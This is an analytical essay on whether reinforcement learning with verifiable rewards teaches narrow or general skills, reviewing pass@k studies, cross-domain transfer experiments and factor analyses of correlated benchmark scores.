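A model's pass@k on a benchmark is its average pass@k over the problems, and pass@1 is the ordinary score. Suppose model A has probability p = 0.05 of solving each problem in one attempt. Model B has p = 0.5 on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

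| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 0.603 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

B is far better for someone who wants one answer, but A overtakes it at the 18th attempt, so A is better for someone who can check a hundred answers automatically, for instance by running a program's tests.

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the training objective J(θ) is the average pass@1 over the training tasks, so it is higher for B than for A.

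### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tend to solve more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared each base model with a version trained by RLVR on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The base models overtook the trained ones once the number of attempts per problem reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming tests and mathematics problems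 with pictures showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model found new solutions. On the AIME 2024 contest, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Judging by the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, it seemed likely to give such answers often itself, though this check covered only two problems. They conclude that RLVR makes a model find good solutions sooner but doesn't teach it new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every k they tried.

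Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, a model trained with verifiable rewards solves fewer problems than its base model, even on tasks much like those it trained on. This differs from the narrowness that critics of benchmark-shaped training expect, which is poor performance on unfamiliar tasks. Solving fewer problems over many attempts doesn't affect someone who reads only one answer, but it matters when a program can check many attempts and keep the best. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and automated search are most useful on problems a model solves only rarely.

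### Lucky guesses

One reply is that large values of k reward guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the written reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on mathematics. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

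They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and the model reasons correctly in a fifth of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning score 0.64 above that on average, and the others score 0.16 below, so training makes correct reasoning more common. This works as long as correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer, but flawed reasoning that does reach it still earns the full reward. Late in their training run, many correct answers to easy questions still came with flawed reasoning.

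Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same crossing on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. They also read solutions to the AIME problems that each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. That sample is tiny, but Wen and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because an AI model with 8 billion weights judged the reasoning and may have marked down base-model answers that were merely untidy or incomplete.

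Wen and colleagues report another result that supports the critics. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva under the stricter measure. They think this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. If so, a fairly small change in subject and format canceled the benefit.

### Longer training

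Another reply, from the 2025 project ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), is that earlier experiments may have stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, on tasks from several domains, and argued that this expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested the released ProRL model and three others on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem. The differences in the table are in percentage points, and a negative number means the base model did better.

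| Model | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% | 80% | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The loss at large k was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the two larger ones. So prolonged training gave ProRL the biggest gain in ordinary accuracy but didn't prevent a loss at large k, at least on contest mathematics. On 542 programming problems, Yang found no significant loss for ProRL under a reasonable limit on answer length.

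Yang also found that the original evidence for such crossings was weaker than it looked. Under the usual test conditions, only one of nine public models met the statistical standard for a crossing, and only barely. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. The curves for all four crossed on the graph, but the differences were only one or two points on a thousand problems, so chance could explain most of these crossings.

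The limit on answer length also affected the results. Tests count answers that exceed the limit as wrong, and base models tend to write long answers. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model behind DeepScaleR exceeded the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, the base model did not overtake DeepScaleR at large k when the limit was 8,000 tokens. It did at 16,000 and 32,000, but the result was statistically significant only at 32,000. Short limits can therefore hide a loss at large k. They also exaggerate the gain at k = 1, because part of that gain comes from learning to finish within the limit.

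### Problems gained and problems lost

Yang's counts suggest that the two-point difference at k = 128 reflects gains and losses that nearly cancel, rather than RLVR changing almost nothing at the limits of a model's ability. ProRL never solved 33 of the 1,060 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and the overall difference implies that it solved about 11 that the base model never had.

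Neither number is exact, because a model that fails 128 times might succeed on the next attempt. But some of the losses are real. In another of Yang's tests of ProRL, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

The effect varies between problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. On problems they had lost the ability to solve, the trained models usually repeated one wrong answer. In one case, the model identified the key to the problem, that two regions overlapped, but then rejected that observation and gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine such problems, ProRL finished correctly only 17% of the time. Yang's explanation is that training strengthens whichever answer is already most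 common, which hurts performance when that answer is wrong.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to how training divides effort among problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each problem per pass through the set. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on a single attempt (pass@1) is probably near 1/8. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, yet most of the training went to problems like this.

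Late in training, between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two benchmarks that weren't in the training data rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

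They then trained a copy only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With the usual method, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails, so they gave failed attempts a negative reward, which pushed the model away from its wrong answers. This copy's pass@256 was higher than the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

A more refined version, which gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO, the standard algorithm, lowered it to 46.7%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 10-point gain is three problems. On three larger benchmarks, the new method kept pass@256 level with the base model or slightly above it, while GRPO lowered it. But on most of them, the new method improved ordinary accuracy (pass@1) somewhat less than GRPO did. On MATH-500, for example, pass@1 reached 75.6%, compared with 77.5% for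 GRPO.

These results make it hard to argue that RLVR can only concentrate a model on what it already knew. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, under two assumptions, that every update that improves pass@1 eventually falls behind the base model at large k. One assumption is, roughly, that the model has no good alternative solution for the hardest problems. In simulations, the base model overtook the trained one in all 400 cases where this assumption held and in none where it didn't. The theorem is therefore better read as describing when coverage shrinks than as showing that it always does.

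In Yang's most controlled experiment, imitation avoided the loss. Yang trained four copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and a fifth to imitate reference solutions, then tested them all on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts at each. With one attempt per problem, a typical GRPO copy gained 23 points and the imitating copy gained 12. But all four GRPO copies fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. By 4,096 attempts they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, gaps too small to rule out chance, while the imitating copy had solved 24 more. GRPO also reduced the variety of answers more than imitation did. The base model gave 18 different answers to a typical problem, the imitating copy about 9, and the GRPO copies about 4.

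### From bug reports to mathematics

Researchers use pass@k to compare a model's performance before and after training on problems similar to those it was trained on. To learn whether the training also helps elsewhere, they have to test the model on other subjects. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) did this in *SWE-RL* with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, where most of the team worked.

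The model trained only on bug reports and the relevant code from public GitHub projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. The grader scored each change from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matched the human developer's change, without running tests, and gave −1 if the format was wrong. After 1,600 training steps, the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified by generating 500 candidate fixes per issue and submitting one. The evaluation also covered subjects that weren't in the training.

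| Test | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Write short functions | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (two versions) | Write code that uses libraries | 28.4 and 29.1 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
| CRUXEval-I | Work out a program's input | 60.5 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval-O | Work out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | Contest mathematics | 63.2 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | The same | 70.9 | 73.7 |
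| MMLU | Academic exam | 86.5 | 86.8 |

None of the scores fell, which is evidence against the idea that training on material like SWE-bench's makes a model worse at other things. The gain in mathematics was 10.5 points under strict rules for presenting the answer, but only 2.8 when the graders also accepted another common format. So nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from following the required format, a plausible side effect of a reward that punished badly formatted changes.

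The gains in reasoning about code are larger and harder to dismiss. But a second copy, trained to imitate written solutions to similar issues along with general coding and chat data, also gained 8 and 13 points on the two CRUXEval tests. Unlike the RL-trained copy, it got worse at writing functions and using libraries. Wei and colleagues didn't train a copy by reinforcement learning on another subject, so the experiment can't show whether software was a particularly good source of general skill.

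### Reasoning Gym

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) made it easier to vary the subject. It is a library of more than 100 programs, each of which generates endless puzzles of one type and checks the answers. The subjects include algebra, algorithms, logic, geometry and games.

Researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, each on one category of puzzles. They first tested each copy on a type of puzzle from its category that they had left out of training. Accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic and 2.0 in a category called cognition. In games, it rose from 0 to 3.3%, which is fewer than two puzzles out of 50.

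They then tested copies on categories that weren't in their training at all. The table shows some of the results, including all the losses.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Algebra | Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Logic | Graph problems | 19.8% | 28.9% |
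| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Games | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.3% |

In this table, skill does not decline steadily with distance from the training tasks. Training on algorithms raised algebra scores by 29 points, more than training on other algebra puzzles had raised scores on the algebra puzzle that was left out, though the two tests differed. The games result is especially odd, because the copy trained on games soon stopped improving at games yet gained 22 points in algebra.

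Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach a model to work within constraints, which helps in algebra. A more mundane explanation is that the small model had been failing partly because it gave up early or presented its answers badly, which any training with an automatic check would have corrected. The training did include a separate reward for format. Persistence and clear formatting are useful and do transfer, but a model needs to learn them only once.

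After training on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles, the Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, an established benchmark. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the same categories for longer, improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, another established benchmark, both gained half a point, well within the margin of error. Llama's small gains despite longer training suggest that the puzzles did not teach the models much mathematics.

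### Which subjects transfer

More recent studies have trained models on one domain at a time and compared the effects on others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers all twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain, using four domains that include mathematics, general reasoning and SQL (a language for querying databases). Results improved in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped every other domain, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, in general reasoning. The worst result was a 4.0-point drop in mathematics after training on SQL. SQL results improved little after training on any other domain.

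These figures are statistical lower bounds on accuracy, so they show the direction of transfer better than its size. They also conflict with one training-task seller's remark that mathematics transfers less well than other subjects. He may have been thinking of office work, which none of these experiments tested.

Training on mathematics helped with SQL, but not the reverse. The distance between the two subjects is the same in both directions, which suggests that distance can't be the whole explanation. Premise two of the charge treats all training tasks at a given distance as equally narrow, but it would be more accurate to say that only some subjects teach widely useful habits.

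*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer depends strongly on the subject a model trains on, and proposes to use this during training. A common way to choose the next tasks is to pick the domain where the model is learning fastest, but progress there may do nothing for the rest. The proposed method estimates how much a training step in one domain would help the others. The calculus behind this kind of estimate is simple. If J_A and J_B are the expected rewards in domains A and B, a small step of size η that improves A changes B by approximately:

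η ∇J_A · ∇J_B

The two gradients (∇) are the directions in which the weights would move to improve performance in each domain. When they point in similar directions, the product is positive and practice on A helps with B. When the product is zero, practice on A has no effect on B, and when it's negative, practice on A makes performance on B worse.

Transfer can also occur within a subject when the form of the task changes. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, practiced finding counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a separate program for each statement checked its work. Its success rate in real analysis rose from 0.23 to 0.46, although that field made up 6.7% of the training problems. Averaged over four training runs, the model also improved on four standard mathematics benchmarks. The training included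 none of the benchmarks' questions and no practice in their answer formats, so this is a cleaner case of transfer than SWE-RL's gain on MATH. An earlier stage of training by imitation had not produced the same benefit.

Training on mathematics alone transfers less readily to tasks without a right answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics with training on chat requests, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 prompts. When the training combined both kinds of prompt and a single reward model scored them, the model kept its gains in mathematics and added most of the available gains on open-ended requests. The model therefore learned things from the chat requests that it had not learned from mathematics. Amodei's claim that training on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones may still be true, but training on both was more effective in this experiment.

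The same study found that training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains on checkable tasks. That is very little material for learning new mathematics, so it seems more likely that the training mostly drew out ability the model had acquired from text, as Yue and colleagues argue.

### What decides the outcome

The effect of training depends heavily on the starting model. Yang tested the same training recipe on several Qwen models. On the version with 1.5 billion weights, the trained copy beat its base model by 38 points even at k = 128, mainly because it had learned to end its answers, which the base model had failed to do in 78% of attempts. With 7 billion weights, the base model nearly always finished its answers, and it beat the trained copy by 2.5 points at k = 128.

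A wider variety of training tasks usually helps, as it did with new constraints in instruction following. In the experiment on distance described earlier, the narrowest training, on a single cluster of similar problems, lowered scores on the problems least like them. In Reasoning Gym, models trained on whole categories of puzzles mostly improved on other tasks. The two experiments used different base models and tests, so variety may not be the only reason their results differ.

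Variety in the training problems may also explain why more training helped in one case and hurt in another. Chen and colleagues repeated the same 7,500 problems 20 times, and stopping after five passes would have kept most of the accuracy gain with less loss in pass@k at large k. ProRL trained for longer on a broader mix and achieved a large gain, though performance on some problems also fell. Nobody has trained the same model for the same time on a narrow set and a broad one, then measured both pass@k and transfer.

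The mix of easy and hard training problems affects coverage. Chen and colleagues left out problems that the model solved in at least six of eight attempts. In one comparison, this raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 80.8%, almost exactly the base model's level, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 35.0%. A lab that advertises single-attempt scores would have little reason to accept that trade.

### Small models and frontier training

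Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and even SWE-RL's model had only 70 billion. Academic teams can seldom afford to train larger ones this way. The leading labs use larger models, many more kinds of task, and long sessions with tools instead of single written answers. Yue and colleagues themselves say that larger scale and interaction over many turns might allow RLVR to produce new abilities.

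Training probably transfers less between subjects in frontier models than experiments on small models suggest. Much of the gain in SWE-RL, and perhaps in Reasoning Gym, came from getting better at following formats and finishing answers. A frontier model already does both, so its further gains would have to come from something else, and these experiments provide less evidence about that.

Small models may also exaggerate the loss of coverage, but the evidence is less clear. In Yang's main test, the models with 1.5 billion weights lost coverage, while those with 7 billion showed no significant loss. The loss might disappear with size, but the larger models also had different training recipes, and a test with 128 attempts can't rule out a loss at 1,000.

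The Surge experiment, which used a model with a trillion weights, comes closest to frontier scale. The model improved on every coding benchmark, and on one its score rose from 0 to 7.6%. Even the rise from 0 doesn't establish a new ability, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will usually score 0 on a short test with one attempt per task. RLVR could then raise its success rate without teaching it to do anything it couldn't do before.

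The leading labs could test this on their own models, since they have the versions from before and after reinforcement learning and outsiders don't. They would need far more problems than a contest provides. Yang compares two ways of using about a million attempts, split evenly between a base model and its trained version. With 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per model at each, a test would have an 88% chance of detecting a small loss like DeepScaleR's. With 1,000 problems and 512 attempts, the chance would be only 49%. On the 30 problems of a single AIME, a two percent loss is less than one problem.

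## What correlated benchmark scores say about a general ability

Outsiders can't compare a leading model with its earlier versions, but they can compare it with other models. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science questions too. This correlation seems to be evidence against the claim that training tasks modeled on benchmarks teach only narrow skills. If they did, we might expect a model's results in different subjects to be largely unrelated. The strength of this evidence depends on why the scores rise together.

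Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a coding score is almost as good a guide to a model's rank in mathematics as another mathematics score. Some pairs had very few models in common, though, and Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the figures, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark.

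### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of this pattern a single number can capture. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and subtracts each benchmark's average from its column. It then gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. PCA uses the weights, of a fixed overall size, that spread the models' totals furthest apart. These totals are the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining differences as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

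The usual summary is the share of the table's variance that a component accounts for. If there are K benchmarks with equal spread, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is:

(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

With ten unrelated benchmarks, the share is 10%. With ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, it's 73%.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran this analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks. He dropped benchmarks created before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, he kept the best one. He then converted scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. Finally, he estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer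 matches more weight.

The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the largest weight at 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23. A model with a high score on this component therefore generally does better on nearly all the benchmarks. Filling in missing scores from similar models probably makes the data look slightly more orderly than a complete table would, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks also have similar scores on the rest.

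The second component was much smaller. Burnham compared it with what PCA finds in random data of the same shape, and it was borderline significant. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Agentic | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Agentic | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Agentic | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Agentic | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Vision | −0.35 |
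| VPCT | Vision | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham at first described this component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague he showed it to said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses and is a poor guide to its overall ability.

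### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index itself, known as ECI, assumes from the start that one number describes each model. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a benchmark has difficulty 140 and α is 0.1, a model with capability 130 should score 27% on it, and a model with capability 150 should score 73%.

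Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Because many models have taken more than one benchmark, it can place an old, easy test and a new, hard one on the same scale even if no model has taken both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), acknowledges that a single capability number can't fully describe a model, since one model may be better at coding and another at understanding pictures. But it finds that this number predicts most benchmark scores well.

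### Deep or contingent

Burnham gives two possible reasons why one number works so well. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to do different work to improve each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all that work, and all the scores go up.

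AI history has examples of both narrow and general skills. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

The claim that benchmark-like training produces narrow skills assumes that practice on one kind of task does little for others. Even if that is true, benchmark scores would still be highly correlated if labs trained models for many kinds of benchmark. A lab could buy training tasks for mathematics, coding, science and office work, and its model would improve on all four kinds of benchmark but remain weak at anything the lab hadn't bought tasks for. Correlated scores therefore don't refute the claim, because they come from the same benchmarks that critics say labs prepare for.

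Burnham takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks labs' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, but notes that they might spend the money even if skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over very well to other tasks. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still listed why benchmark scores correlate as an open question.

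An independent reasoning test outside Epoch's data, described in the forum post *Starburst*, gave a similar picture of Claude. According to the post, other major labs kept overtaking each other on the test while Anthropic's models stayed below what it calls the "reasoning threshold". Claude Opus 4.5 was the first Anthropic model to cross it and was still noticeably behind the leaders. The testers wondered whether Anthropic was deliberately holding back general intelligence in its public models. Burnham has a simpler explanation, which is that a lab that focuses on coding agents may not improve as fast at other things.

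### Taking out the calendar

Newer models tend to be better than older ones, and this alone can make two scores correlate. Take four successive models from one lab and two skills, A and B. The trend columns give the straight line that best fits each skill's scores over the four releases.

| Model | A | B | Trend for A | Trend for B | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 20 | 23 | 21.2 | 2 | −1.2 |
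| Second | 35 | 44 | 41 | 40.4 | −6 | 3.6 |
| Third | 65 | 56 | 59 | 59.6 | 6 | −3.6 |
| Fourth | 75 | 80 | 77 | 78.8 | −2 | 1.2 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.94, and the first principal component would account for 97% of the variance. But whenever a model is above the trend in A, it is below the trend in B. Once we subtract the trends, the correlation is −1. It looks as though the lab had fixed resources for each release, and putting more into one skill left less for the other.

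So two skills can have a correlation of 0.94 even if they strictly trade off at any given time. In that case, a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month should expect the one with the higher score in A to have the lower score in B.

This doesn't establish that A and B are separate abilities. If a single underlying ability had risen steadily from release to release, subtracting the trend would have removed it too. The remaining deviations might then be minor differences in emphasis, or chance. Chance is a serious possibility with so few models. If the deviations were random and unrelated, a correlation above 0.95 or below -0.95 would turn up about one time in five.

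The example also shows why the signs of the weights matter. After we subtract the trends, a single component accounts for all the variance, but its weight is positive on one skill and negative on the other. It therefore measures specialization, even though its 100% share of the variance looks like perfect evidence of a general ability.

Real models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with scores on all of five well-known tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those scores. After Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark, it still accounted for 77%. Every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, and the average correlation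 fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did much the same with newer models, using Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from July 2026. The main sample was 96 configurations (some were the same model at different reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. That 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop.

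Models that score higher than expected for their release date in one subject tend to do so in others, so release dates can't fully explain why scores are correlated. But even if each skill had to be trained separately, a rich lab's models could be ahead in every subject because the lab can pay for more training in all of them.

### The size of the model

Model size is another possible explanation for the correlations. In a school, children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that, similarly, when researchers look for a general ability in the scores of open models, the dominant factor they find appears to be mostly a stand-in for the number of weights. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks in Kearns's data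 from 0.64 to 0.48.

This supports the deep reading more than it may seem to, because training a larger network on more text improves performance on many tasks together, without separate work on each. Burnham's deep world would lead us to expect that kind of broad gain. But the gain comes mostly from pre-training, and the charge of narrow skills is about the reinforcement learning that labs do afterwards. The general factor could come from pre-training even if that later training adds only narrow skills.

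### One factor or several

Psychologists have studied correlated test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. The first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores. Researchers have since applied the same methods to language models, mostly factor analysis, which is related to PCA but considers only the variance that tests share.

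Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor among 591 models and 12 tests, which according to Krakauer accounted for about 66% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) in 29 models and 27 tasks. Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the number depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide when another factor is real. A strict rule left one factor in the 2026 leaderboard data.

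The answer also depends on which models are tested. The ADeLe Team, researchers with their own evaluation method, explain that if every model in a generation has some ability, that ability can't account for differences between them, so factor analysis won't find it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. This limitation is serious here because critics are worried about abilities that no current model has.

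Ilić and Gignac prefer to call their factor "achievement" rather than intelligence. Krakauer reports that they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem. Achievement can come from practice, so a critic who thinks training environments modeled on benchmarks produce narrow skills could accept the general factor and keep most of that view.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80% among seven models from the middle of 2024. It was 64% in the last period, which began with the first reasoning models. This decline would fit with labs having started to specialize. But he acknowledges that the last figure comes from only four models, and when he kept the older models in and added newer ones one by one, the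 share stayed above 90% throughout. Models from a single period also differ less in overall ability, which leaves less variation for a general factor to explain.

Krakauer then removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He sees signs of specialization underneath the general factor, but the negative average isn't evidence for it. Because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, removing the first component was almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test then has to be below it on another, and this alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

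Contest mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). The two hard reasoning tests therefore had something in common beyond general ability, as did the two tests of routine execution. But the correlation between contest mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the 2023–24 period to 0.13 in the next.

### Paid work and creative work

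Zhu mainly asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that academic tests don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks in the sample, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, imitate professional or agentic work. These four didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, as we might have expected them to do if labs had prioritized exams over work in training.

Zhu also left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead of an average raised this to 81%. The improvement was just as large for the other eight benchmarks, and it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so there is some structure beyond the general factor, but none specific to the work benchmarks.

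This is mild evidence against the idea that exam scores and work scores diverge, because the eleven predictors for each work benchmark included the other three work benchmarks. The work benchmarks also have fixed tasks and published scores, and labs have as much reason to prepare for GDPval as for a science exam.

Creative tasks may provide better evidence, since a program can seldom mark them right or wrong. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests 83 models in six creative domains and finds that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance. The factor remains after the analysis removes the part that a reasoning test (analogies between strings of letters) can predict. Models that are good at one kind of creative task therefore tend to be good at others, for reasons that the reasoning test doesn't fully capture. But a single reasoning test can't measure everything that newer and larger models do better,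 so the creativity factor may be largely the same as the general factor.

### What one number leaves out

Within the index, a natural measure of a jagged profile is the difference between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score that its ECI predicts:

e(m, b) = score(m, b) − σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

A perfectly even model would score close to its expected score on every benchmark. The older Claude models would score above expected on agentic tasks and below expected on vision. Epoch AI publishes the curve of expected scores for each benchmark, so anyone can look up how far a given model is from it.

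Correlations between benchmarks only measure how models differ from each other. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on counting objects in pictures, and 50, 70 and 90 on mathematics. People average 94 on counting and 79 on mathematics. The best model is then better than people at mathematics and worse at counting, which is clearly a jagged profile. Yet the correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, and one principal component accounts for all the variance. PCA first subtracts each benchmark's average score, which also removes any weakness that all the models share.

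The ADeLe Team call it inconsistent to claim both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. The example shows that both can be true if "jagged" means uneven by human standards. It also means that the general factor doesn't rule out the most worrying form of narrowness. If all labs prepare for the same benchmarks and neglect the same parts of real work, their models will share gaps that no correlation between benchmarks will reveal.

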